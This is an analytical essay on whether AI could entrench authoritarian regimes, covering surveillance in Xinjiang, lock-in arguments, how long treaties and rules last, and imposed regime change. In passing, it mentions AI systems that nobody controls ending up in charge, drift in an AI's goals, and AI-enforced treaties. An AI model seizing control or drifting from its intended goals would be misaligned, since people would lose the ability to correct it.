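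In Xinjiang, technology therefore made an already brutal and labour-intensive campaign more thorough. The campaign required a rich state, a huge supply of officials from outside the target group, and a minority that made up less than 1% of the country's population. A government would find it much harder to treat its whole population this way, because officials and police would have to do it to their own families.

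### Language models in censorship and policing

Most of the evidence so far is about cameras, databases and simple prediction. Language models could have larger effects because they can interpret what people write, but there is much less evidence about how governments use them.

*Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (TechCrunch, 2025) described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flagged sensitive content. The examples included complaints about corrupt police officers and rural poverty, and the instructions gave high priority to subjects that might cause unrest, such as pollution and labour disputes. Nobody has established who built the system or how well it worked.

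OpenAI (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and flag travel by Uyghurs and other people the police considered "high-risk". The request shows that someone wanted such a system, but it doesn't show that anyone built it.

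Beraja and colleagues studied how facial recognition affects unrest, but no study has yet done the same for language models. Such a study would need to show that places where police used language models had less unrest than similar places, or that censors using them stopped protests from spreading.

### What could be tested now

Researchers can use existing data to test whether a particular tool reduces local protest, changes how many people the police hire or arrest, or helps the companies that make it. The data are much less useful for testing whether AI makes regimes last longer, because regimes rarely fall.

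Suppose there were 90 autocracies, and half of them, chosen at random, received AI. Without AI, each would have a 4% chance of falling every year. Suppose also that a new autocracy replaced each one that fell, so each group stayed at 45.

| Effect of AI on the yearly risk | Expected falls in 5 years | Expected falls in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 27 |
| Cuts it in half | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Cuts it to a tenth | 0.9 | 2.7 |

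Over five years, a difference between nine falls and four or five could easily be luck, so even this ideal experiment would need well over a decade to detect a halving of the risk reliably. A cut to a tenth of the risk would probably be visible within five years. Real governments choose their own technology, which makes either reduction harder to detect. But if today's surveillance tools had already entrenched most of the regimes that use them, we should expect far fewer of those regimes to fall, and nobody has shown such a drop.

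Other parts of the worry concern capabilities that no government is known to have yet: AI that reads and understands nearly all of its citizens' private messages, a police force of machines that can make arrests without human officers, and an economy that can do without most of its workers. In January 2026, Iran's government still relied on men who were willing to shoot, so we can learn little from that case about a government that could use force without people's cooperation.

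Reading private messages will probably come first. If Chinese police adopt language models for this in some prefectures before others, economists could repeat the weather test, as long as the government keeps publishing its contracts and someone can still count the protests.

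## How long could an entrenched regime last?

No government has had powerful AI yet, so the prediction that such AI could keep a regime in power for centuries rests on theory. People often treat three different claims as one: that a regime with powerful AI would last decades longer than usual, that it would last for centuries, and that it would never end.

Historically, about 3% of dominant-party regimes such as China's have fallen each year. The table shows how low that rate would have to drop and stay for a regime to have an even chance of reaching each age.

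| Even chance of lasting | Yearly breakdown rate needed | Reduction from 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1.4% | 2-fold |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 4-fold |
| 300 years | 0.23% | 13-fold |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 43-fold |
| 1 million years | 0.00007% | 43,000-fold |

A century in power would be long but conceivable. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years, and China's has already ruled longer. For a regime to last a thousand years would require something new. Military regimes fall about six times as often as monarchies, the widest gap between regime types in the postwar data.

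A regime that faces the same risk of collapse every year, however small, will eventually fall. It has a chance of lasting for ever only if that risk shrinks fast enough that all the future yearly risks add up to a finite number.

### The argument that AI makes permanence possible

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most careful case that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to build an institution that pursued a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The institution's goals could be a dictator's, or they could include protecting democracy. The researchers argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to try it.

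The first premise is that AI could preserve goals exactly. At present, a founder's intentions become less clear as each generation reinterprets them. Writing slowed this down, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by new technology. An AI that had spent years learning a ruler's views could keep answering such questions after the ruler died.

A known way to keep that AI intact is to store several copies and, wherever they differ, use the version that most of them share. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given point, and errors in different copies are independent. The majority among three copies will then be wrong at that point about 0.03% of the time, and the majority among five about 0.001%. Keeping the copies on different continents protects against fires and earthquakes, which would damage everything in one building at once.

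The second premise is that AI systems could carry out the goals faithfully. Human officials have their own ambitions, but engineers might be able to build AI systems that don't, test them in simulated crises and inspect their reasoning. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, because the systems wouldn't need to be smarter than people, and an institution without rivals could use methods too slow and expensive for anyone facing competition. They add that if engineers never solve the problem, ordinary politics probably won't survive either, because AI systems that nobody controls would end up in charge.

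The third premise is that such an institution could prevent anything from disrupting it. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of wiping out humanity or permanently ending civilisation. AI systems that don't depend on harvests would survive most of those disasters. People are the greater danger, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could use AI to watch them. By a rough estimate, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, using AI to watch each of China's 1.4 billion people around the clock would have cost about $120 trillion a year, more than the world economy produced. If the price of computing fell tenfold every decade, which is towards the low end of the historical range they give, the annual cost after twenty years would be about $1.2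 trillion, well under a tenth of China's present output.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third premises solid and the second somewhat less certain. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing if it were willing to give up economic growth and new technology. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible if no aliens interfere, but they claim only that the arguments fairly robustly support a chance of at least 20%.

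All of this applies to what they call a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic superiority over everyone else on Earth. They imagine most of the world's major powers agreeing to set one up. An autocracy facing a hostile coalition would not have that uncontested superiority.

### Why earlier governments did not last

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that AI could remove the reasons past governments failed to last, including rebellion, new technology, interference from abroad, and the ageing and death of rulers.

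Rebellion would be hopeless, they argue, if AI did the work of soldiers and officials and the regime was far stronger than its population.

New technology has undermined old orders by favouring new values. Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once people had invented everything important, or earlier if one coalition was so far ahead that no invention could help its rivals catch up.

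But the first years of powerful AI might be unusually dangerous for autocracies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If a regime's risk of falling depended entirely on how much the world changed, a 3% yearly risk would rise to about 26%. That is an extreme assumption, since rulers would still age at the normal speed. Finnveden and colleagues point out that so much turmoil would also give leaders a strong reason to invest in stability straight away.

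Foreign interference can mean conquest, as when the Allies defeated Nazi Germany, or something subtler. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its long isolation, then took them up again after American warships arrived in 1853.

Rich neighbours can unsettle a regime even without threatening it. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer societies were obviously "richer and happier". Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in both the Soviet Union and China, because it let people with weaker convictions take over. Caplan (2010) later wrote that Gorbachev and his generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power".

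### What Caplan's estimate covers

In his chapter, Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these numbers involve a lot of guesswork, and he published them long before today's AI.

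The 0.1% figure almost follows from the definition, because a world government can hardly emerge if there are always as many countries as there are now. It is therefore very weak evidence of how long one totalitarian state could survive among free ones. Caplan was gloomier about that in a 2009 Econlib post, where he wrote that "with strict internal security and nuclear weapons, Communism could have lasted forever".

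This seems to conflict with his account of Soviet party members losing faith, but both can be true if foreign prosperity weakens a regime only when its leaders are willing to respond to it. North Korea's leaders have not been willing, despite having a rich democracy next door for decades.

### Could a ruler leave power to an AI?

A dictator who fears that his successor will be softer might want one exactly like himself. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI that closely imitates his personality. Copies of it then fill the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered.

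A government run by copies of Stalin seems unlikely to be stable, however. Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness, and Stalin did not like sharing power. A ruler would do better with an AI designed to preserve his system and not to benefit itself, but engineers would first have to solve the problem of making AI pursue the intended goals.

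A ruler who wants an AI to succeed him also needs other people to accept it. While he is alive, an AI that is ready to replace him gives plotters an alternative government. After he dies, his colleagues could switch it off, or retrain it and present their own wishes as his. The AI would be much safer from them if machines already enforced its orders. Insiders might also keep it to avoid a power struggle, since an AI that belonged to no faction could be a convenient choice.

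Past evidence suggests this would not lengthen a regime's life by much. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most regimes also survive when a ruler dies in office. But these findings come from a world in which coups and uprisings remove many rulers before they die. If AI prevented those, death would account for a larger share of the remaining danger to a regime.

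An AI successor might do more to stop a regime from softening than to prolong it. The Chinese Communist Party stayed in power after Mao died, but Deng Xiaoping let people return to relatively normal lives. If an AI loyal to Mao's ideas had taken over, the party might have lasted no longer than it has, but life under it could have been far worse.

Regimes might also try to shape future generations. MacAskill expects most new minds to be AIs, whose makers could design them to support the government. A dictator would not need to spy on a population he knew would never rebel. Caplan had a similar worry about genetics, and doubled his estimate to 10% for a world with cheap genetic screening for personality and extensive government regulation of it.

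### When an AI's goals drift

Error correction protects stored data from damage, but it doesn't prevent changes that come from learning, and an AI that runs a country has to learn. Suppose it is instructed to keep the Party in power. A century later, the Party might have split in two, or most of its members might be AIs. It would then be unclear what the original instruction meant, even though it was still intact.

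Finnveden and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out every source of drift, but they suggest ways to contain it. The institution could reset its systems often, and have systems with little exposure to the world supervise those with more. For hard decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently, and have them vote. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

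Voting works well against random drift. If nine copies each have an independent 10% chance of answering a question wrongly, the majority will be wrong about 0.09% of the time. But copies of one model tend to fail together, and if an argument that persuades one persuades them all, the chance of a wrong answer is still 10%. Briefing the copies differently would only partly solve this.

An institution that was frightened enough could go further and ban the ideas that cause trouble, or halt philosophy and technology altogether. This is the best remedy for drift and would probably work, but it also depends on dominance, since only an institution with no rivals could do it safely.

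### From ten years to for ever

A regime would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which the leaders of a world government first make it very likely that they will keep power for ten years. They use those ten years to secure the next twenty, then those twenty to secure another forty, and so on.

Longer guarantees are not enough on their own. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, however long it lasts. Their yearly risk keeps halving, but after ten stages, or about 10,000 years, their chance of still being in charge is 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk per stage also keeps halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of ruling for ever. To stop its chance of survival from falling towards zero, a regime has to make each guarantee more reliable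 than the previous one, and keep doing so against opponents it cannot foresee.

MacAskill's main thesis does not require any regime to survive that long. He sees lock-in as a large amount of path dependence that is predictable in advance, with no sharp line between the two. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence, its system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, yet the long-run future could still be better or worse than if the other country had won. He expects the variance in the future's possible value to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

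A change of hegemon could affect people for thousands of years even if every government involved fell within a century, so the claim that its effects would last does not imply a permanent dictatorship.

MacAskill answers the objection that history never settles down by comparing history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until friction stops it. He suggests that ageless rulers, the end of invention and a single global power could have the same effect on history as friction has on the ball. A world of rival states lacks at least the single global power.

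### A world with several AI powers

Amodei answers that a regime need not rule the world to repress its own people. MacAskill agrees that a single country could use AI to lock in its own system, and says this could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of global power. That would require defence to stay much easier than attack. Castles and trenches once gave defenders such an advantage, until new weapons removed it.

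Historical data give a rough idea of how long a regime could last if AI removed every danger except foreign occupation. In the data that Geddes and colleagues collected, which cover 4,587 years of combined rule, foreign occupation ended three regimes, a rate of about 0.065% a year. If occupation stayed this rare, the regime would have roughly an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

This calculation is generous. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the count leaves out Vietnam's overthrow of the Khmer Rouge. The data also begin in 1946, so they contain no world war. If a great war brought down half of all autocracies once every 200 years, a typical regime would last no more than about 200 years, however well it controlled its own people. Centuries of rule are conceivable in a divided world if AI controls people within a state as well as Amodei fears, but permanent rule would also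 require peace to last forever.

Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold. He thinks powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. The runaway lead he fears could also upset the balance. Rulers in both blocs are fairly safe from conquest while deterrence lasts, but if it fails, one bloc may defeat the other. That may be the worst danger of a divided world, because the winner might be the authoritarian bloc, which would then have the dominance that Finnveden and colleagues assume.

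Rivalry would unsettle regimes in peacetime too. A government with powerful enemies can't freeze technology to protect its AI from drift, and has to keep adopting systems it doesn't fully understand. It also can't easily hide its rivals' success from its own leaders, who need accurate information to compete. But if AI systems did most of the regime's work, it would rely on far fewer people who could lose faith in it. Trade is a weaker threat than it looks. Patel pointed out that engagement with China since the 1970s has made more than a billion people much better off, and the Communist Party still rules.

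### Would falling behind bring a regime down?

An autocracy that closed itself off or distrusted its own AI might fall far behind, but Patel's North Korean example suggests it could still keep power.

His point is strong because a government that wants to repress its citizens needs better AI than they have, while its ability to deter other states depends on how its AI compares with theirs. A ten-year-old model that can read every text message is still useful to the secret police if the people sending the messages have no AI. It would become less useful if citizens could smuggle in foreign models that helped them hide.

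Poverty alone might not bring the regime down either. Amodei suggests that AI could sustain economic growth of 10–20% a year. If a democracy grew at 15% a year and an equally rich autocracy at 3%, the democracy would be about thirty times as rich after 31 years. The South Korean central bank estimates roughly the same gap in income per person between the two Koreas now, and the North Korean regime is still in power. After 60 years the gap would be more than 700-fold, far larger than any in modern experience. A democracy that far ahead might be able to disarm the autocracy without much of a fight, so the regime's survival could depend on whether the democracy chose to leave it alone.

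A poor regime with weak AI might need a patron, as North Korea has needed China, and in a world of two blocs it would probably find one. But regimes that depend on the same patron can fall together. When Moscow stopped protecting its allies in 1989, communist governments across Eastern Europe collapsed within months of one another.

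## Why might the first rules for AI be hard to change?

Amodei wants democracies to have more bargaining power when states negotiate the rules for AI. This advantage matters much more if the first rules keep shaping later ones. Some agreements between states have long outlasted the balance of power that produced them, while others collapsed within fifteen years because one party no longer accepted its share.

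### How a head start can last

An urn contains two red balls and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and does this thousands of times. Each red draw makes the next red draw more likely. The share of red balls eventually settles, and there is a 75% chance that it settles above half. If the urn had started with one ball of each colour, the chance would have been 50%. Adding a single red ball makes a big difference at the start but much less later.

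| Balls in the urn, half of them red | Red's chance of a long-run majority after someone adds one more red ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 51% |

Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) uses a similar urn to explain why early political choices can be so hard to reverse. He focuses on processes with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive and the path harder to leave.

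The economist Brian Arthur identified four sources of increasing returns in technology, and all of them could apply to some rules for AI. Suppose a group of countries agrees on a system for checking how data centres use their chips. The countries pay for inspectors and redesigned chips at the start, and won't want to pay again for a different system. Their inspectors get better with practice. Chipmakers prefer to build one design for everyone, so the system becomes more useful as more countries join. Governments that expect the system to become the standard will join early, to avoid being stuck with one that nobody else uses.

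Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance events could lock an economy into an inferior technology that ordinary taxes and subsidies would not easily dislodge. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David wrote about in 1985, although critics deny that a better keyboard lost out. Two of those critics, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, argue that avoidable mistakes of this kind are rare because investors can profit by backing whatever will work better in the long run.

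Pierson replies that politics has no equivalent of those investors. Nobody can patent a better constitution, and a politician who faces an election in two years has little reason to pursue benefits that arrive in twenty. People who design political institutions also deliberately make them hard to change, because they expect their opponents to take charge one day.

Most of Pierson's examples, however, come from politics within countries, where a government can force people to obey rules they dislike. No authority can force the most powerful states to obey, and Pierson accepts that models of competition may be more useful for studying international relations than for studying most of politics.

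A technical standard becomes more attractive as more countries adopt it, but some rules for AI might not have these increasing returns. Countries may be more tempted to break a limit on autonomous weapons when others obey it, because a country that cheats would then face weaker opponents. Early technical standards are therefore more likely to last than early arms limits, unless something else keeps countries to the limits.

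The urn is also a poor model of history in some ways. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, points out that the order of past draws makes no difference to what happens next. After ten red draws and five blue ones, the chance of drawing red is the same whatever order they came in. So the urn can't show why it might matter whether states sign a treaty before or after they build a weapon.

Page also distinguishes between history that shapes particular events and history that changes where things end up. The California gold rush affected which parts of the American West people settled first, but they would probably have moved west without it. He describes another urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with an extra ball of the *opposite* colour. This urn drifts towards half red and half blue whatever mix it starts with. International politics sometimes works this way, since weaker states may band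 together against the strongest one.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on which rule

States can all want a common rule and still disagree about which one to adopt. Suppose two blocs, A and B, would both benefit from a shared system for reporting AI accidents. Under A's design, A gains 30 and B gains 20. Under B's design, A gains 20 and B gains 30. Without a shared system, neither gains anything. Each bloc prefers its own design but would rather accept the other's than have no shared system.

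Now suppose that A could gain 15 by running a system with its allies alone, while B would still gain nothing without A. Then only A can hold out for the design it prefers. The political scientist Jack Knight used games like this to argue that power shapes social rules more than most economists think (Farrell, 2024, *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*). Once both blocs use A's design, neither gains by abandoning it unless the other does too, so the design could survive even if A later lost its advantage.

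In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner found a similar pattern in the history of international communications. Before the 1970s, states had little trouble dividing up radio frequencies, because they mostly wanted to avoid interfering with one another's signals. Disputes became more serious when new technologies changed what states wanted and how much power they had. The outcome then depended mainly on which states had more bargaining power.

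Krasner's history supports Amodei's premise that the rules reflect who is strong. It lends less support to the premise that early rules last, because the old arrangements did little to constrain states once technology had changed their interests and power. AI could change both more often than radio did.

Krasner also found that when one side was much stronger and there was no agreement on basic principles, no shared rules emerged. The stronger states did what they wanted, as they did when their satellites began to observe other countries from space. A very large lead in AI could therefore result in no agreed rules.

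### When the weaker side catches up

Bargaining theory gives a more general reason to expect early rules to break down. Suppose two countries, A and B, have to divide something worth 100 units. If they fight over it, each would lose 10 units, whoever wins. The conflict could be a war or a campaign of sanctions and cyberattacks. Country A has a 70% chance of winning and taking everything.

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100. A has a 70% chance of winning a conflict over it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can then expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a conflict, and B can expect 20. Both do better with any deal that gives A between 60 and 80, so they might agree on 70 for A and 30 for B. If the odds later become even, each side can expect 40 from a conflict. B is receiving only 30, so it has a reason to reopen the deal.

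B would have kept the deal if its chance of winning had risen only to 40% or less. It would also have kept the deal if reopening it had cost 25 instead of 10, because B could then have expected only 25 from a conflict at even odds. The same is true if cooperation had started to give B another 15 units that a conflict would destroy. Early rules can therefore survive if they slow shifts in power, cost a lot to replace, or come to benefit both sides.

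A deal can also fail before the odds change. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains that a side that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will have a reason to break them later. The side that is stronger now may therefore prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

Suppose A and B divide 100 units every year. If they fight now, the winner takes all the units from this year on. A has a 70% chance of winning now but only an even chance next year, and fighting loses A 10 units. Over ten years, A can expect 0.7 × 1,000 − 10 = 690 units from fighting now. If the two sides split each later year's units evenly, the most B can offer A for peace is all 100 units this year and 50 in each of the next nine, or 550 in total, so A fights. Over only two years, A could expect 130 units from fighting and up to 150 from peace, so the two sides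 could reach a deal.

Dustin Tingley argues in *The Dark Side of the Future* that expecting to deal with one another for a long time can make states more likely to fight when one side expects its bargaining strength to grow. People usually expect long relationships to make states more cooperative. Tingley's argument suggests that early rules for AI could be harder to negotiate, because governments that believe the first rules will last for centuries have more reason to fight over them.

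### Rules that lasted and rules that did not

**The Security Council veto.** In 1945, the United Nations Charter gave the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its decisions. Britain and France have since lost their empires, and India, Germany and Japan have sought permanent seats without success. Changing the Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members, so each can protect its own veto.

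The veto has also lasted because it harms other countries less than it seems to. Powerful states often act without the Council's approval, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003 and Russia did in Ukraine in 2022. A rising power that resents the veto can usually pursue its interests outside the Council, which makes the veto more durable but also less important.

The history of China's permanent seat on the UN Security Council should worry anyone who hopes to write lasting rules that favour democracies. American leaders wanted China to have the seat because they expected it to be a friendly power. The Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, and in 1971 the UN gave the seat to their government. The rule stayed the same, but it now gave a veto to a government the Americans would not have chosen.

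The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are the same five that hold a veto on the UN Security Council. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since then, but the cut-off date has not changed.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best example of an early rule that helped keep itself in place. By making it harder for other countries to build nuclear weapons, the treaty slowed the shift in power that would have undermined it. Countries without the bomb also benefited, because their neighbours accepted the same limits and they received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons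 by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, though this is also partly because the United States and the Soviet Union protected their allies.

The treaty's members originally agreed to decide after 25 years whether to keep it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. Japan could have three tons for every five that the United States or Britain had. American codebreakers read Japan's telegrams during the talks, so the American negotiators knew Japan would accept this ratio. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

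Japan had not become strong enough to win a naval race, so this case does not fit the simple bargaining model well. The bigger change was inside Japan, where officers who rejected the ratio had gained influence. Later events fit Powell's argument better. Once the United States began building a much larger navy, Japanese planners expected their own fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's strength in 1941 to about 30% by 1944. This was one reason Japan attacked when it did.

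**The Baruch Plan.** In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, with inspections and punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

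Even a monopoly on nuclear weapons did not get the United States an agreement. Stalin had good reason to expect the monopoly to end, and the United States was not prepared to start a war to impose the plan, so he could do better by waiting than by signing. The two countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than twenty years later, when both had large arsenals and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

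Four famous cases can't show how often early rules last. But the Baruch Plan is a serious problem for the idea that a large lead will bring a rival to accept the leader's terms. Amodei could reply that a lead in AI would be easier to use than a nuclear monopoly, because the leading side could disable a rival's computers without killing anyone, and could offer medicines and economic growth as well as make threats.

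### Why would the stronger side limit itself?

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry explains why the winners of great wars sometimes accept limits on their own power. A country that has just won can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that bind everyone, including itself. Ikenberry argues that the third option can benefit the winner because weaker states are more willing to join an order in which the strongest state can't do whatever it likes, and because the rules may go on serving that state after its power has declined.

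His main example is the United States after 1945, which gave its allies a voice in bodies such as NATO. He thinks democracies are better placed to make this kind of bargain because foreigners can watch their debates and lobby their officials, and so find their promises easier to believe. This is one of the better arguments for Amodei's hope that a coalition of democracies could create an order that others would want to join.

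But the order Ikenberry admires mostly bound America's allies, and the Soviet Union stayed outside much of it. The leading state can also withdraw its support. The United States helped create the World Trade Organization, then blocked appointments to its appeals body until it stopped working in December 2019.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests a similar bargain over superintelligence. China might let the United States develop it alone if the United States could credibly promise to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. He argues that the United States should be willing to share, because a guaranteed 80% of an enormous prize is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. He also calls the bargain "a hard ask". The promise would have to hold after one side had become much stronger, which is when, by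 Powell's argument, that side would have the most reason to break it.

MacAskill also wants new institutions to expire unless their members renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should lapse after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones after five years. Making the first terms temporary helped persuade other countries to join the Americans.

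Expiry dates on the first rules would reduce what each side could lose in the first negotiation, which should make a deal easier to reach. They would also give each side less reason to rush to gain leverage beforehand. But a twenty-year term could be far too long if AI progress sped up, so MacAskill suggests that rules could instead expire after the world had used a certain amount of computation.

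### What AI could change

Rivals usually catch up with the leader in a new technology, but AI could help the leader pull further ahead. Suppose one country always stays six months ahead of another. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. In his Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill expects that a small lead could become decisive in this way.

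The first rules might not last even if one side had a decisive lead. The leader could enforce the rules it liked, but it could also break promises it had made when it was weaker. A rival that expected this would have a reason to steal the leader's technology or sabotage its data centres before the gap grew too wide. If the rival caught up instead, it would have a reason to renegotiate the rules. Amodei himself told Patel that "the other side is always catching up". If he is right, the terms that democracies win when their lead is largest may be the hardest to keep.

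AI might also let states bind themselves in a way they can't today. MacAskill imagines two countries that agree on a treaty and build all their military and police AI to obey it. Each side would have to inspect the other's systems and confirm that they would refuse any order to break the treaty. In the bargaining example above, B could not reopen the 70/30 deal when the odds became even, because its own forces would refuse to fight for a better one.

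This would solve Powell's problem in principle, but engineers can't yet reliably read an AI's goals from the numbers that make it up. Each side would also have to be sure the other had no hidden army. A country that expected to grow stronger would be unlikely to sign permanent terms based on its present weakness. It would want a larger share from the start, or an expiry date.

A binding treaty could also protect authoritarian governments. An AI-enforced promise by each bloc never to attack or undermine the other would remove much of the remaining danger to a regime that fully controls its own people. Democracies might accept such a promise to avoid a catastrophic war, and that could help the regimes on the other side last.

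Rules about who owns what could be especially hard to change, because they give the winners the means to defend their share. In MacAskill's most extreme example, whoever first claims a star system could keep it indefinitely, if defending it turns out to be much easier than conquering it. A rule that divided the world's AI chips between countries could have a similar effect on a smaller scale, if the countries with the largest shares could use their chips to stay ahead.

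### Is there a critical window?

Amodei expects a critical moment, or a longer "critical window", when one side has a large security advantage and states negotiate. Patel doubts this will happen. He also thinks it is hard to predict who will benefit from AI, because private users in authoritarian countries will have it too.

Patel could be right that no single moment will be decisive but wrong that timing doesn't matter. In the urn, no single draw settles the outcome, but early draws affect it far more than later ones. If AI rules have increasing returns, the chance to shape them could shrink gradually, and nobody could say afterwards when it had ended.

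Amodei could be right about the advantage but wrong about what it would achieve in negotiations. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and produced no agreed rules for the bomb. The first important limits came in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned most nuclear tests. By then the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, and the two superpowers had come close to war over Cuba the year before. Fear after that crisis probably did more than American superiority to bring about the agreement. A serious AI accident could create a better opportunity to agree on rules than a technological lead would.

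States may also have many opportunities to change the first rules. If each major advance in AI gave them a 30% chance of rewriting a particular rule, the original rule would have only about a 17% chance of surviving five advances. Those advances could come within a few years of one another.

The first chance to set rules for AI would matter far more than later ones if something made the outcome permanent, such as a decisive lead, a treaty that AI enforced, or a division of resources that the winners could defend. Otherwise, states would keep renegotiating the rules as their power and interests changed, and democracies would need leverage in every round, not just the first.

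## Can outsiders change an authoritarian regime, by force or by other means?

If AI will soon make some governments almost impossible to remove, the best time to remove them is before they have it. Amodei described this argument for early intervention without endorsing it. Suppose outsiders have a 40% chance of bringing down a regime today, but will have only a 5% chance once the regime can use AI to read every message and replace its soldiers with machines. A coalition that waited for proof that AI entrenches regimes would get it only after the chance of success had fallen to 5%.

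Force has also stopped mass killing, as when Vietnam invaded Cambodia and overthrew the Khmer Rouge, although Vietnam then installed another one-party government. Someone who expects AI to make repression worse and permanent could reasonably think that a war now would kill fewer people than centuries of such rule.

But even if AI would make autocracies harder to remove later, that alone doesn't justify invading now. At the recent breakdown rate of about 4% a year, a third of autocracies would fall within ten years without an invasion. An invasion would also have to succeed, and the new regime would have to be better than the old one. If another dictator takes over, he may get the same AI a few years later.

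### What imposed regime change has achieved

In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), the political scientists Monten and Downes examined 70 cases from the twentieth century to test whether force brings democracy. They counted any case in which one government forced out another country's effective leader and the country remained formally independent. The cases include sponsored coups as well as invasions, and in many of them the leader fell but the regime survived.

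Interveners don't choose their targets at random, so Monten and Downes compared each target with similar countries that nobody had intervened in. On average, the targets became little more democratic than the others and were no more likely to become stable democracies. The Belfer Center's policy brief on the research, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* (2012), adds that democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States no better than other democracies.

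Removing a leader but leaving his institutions in place worked worst. The new leader often had little support at home and was unwilling to risk an election. Outsiders did better when they organised elections and built new institutions, but only in countries that were already fairly rich, had few ethnic divisions or had been democracies before.

Supporters of intervention often cite Germany. Bolton (2026), in *When Regimes Must Change*, complains that critics list failures such as Cuba in 1961 and ignore successes like Germany. Germany and Japan became stable democracies under occupation, but both were already industrial countries with little ethnic division. The Allies also restored democracy in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Those cases show that force can remove an occupier, but they provide little evidence about whether it can create a democracy where none existed.

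The evidence is less negative for interventions that tried to build democratic institutions. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, notes that these efforts had a strong positive relationship with democracy across all 6,618 observations. When Monten and Downes compared only similar countries, the relationship was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. Peceny also notes that the data leave out failed attempts and cases such as El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pushed an ally to liberalise without deposing its leader. He suspects that the effects of adding both kinds of case would roughly cancel out.

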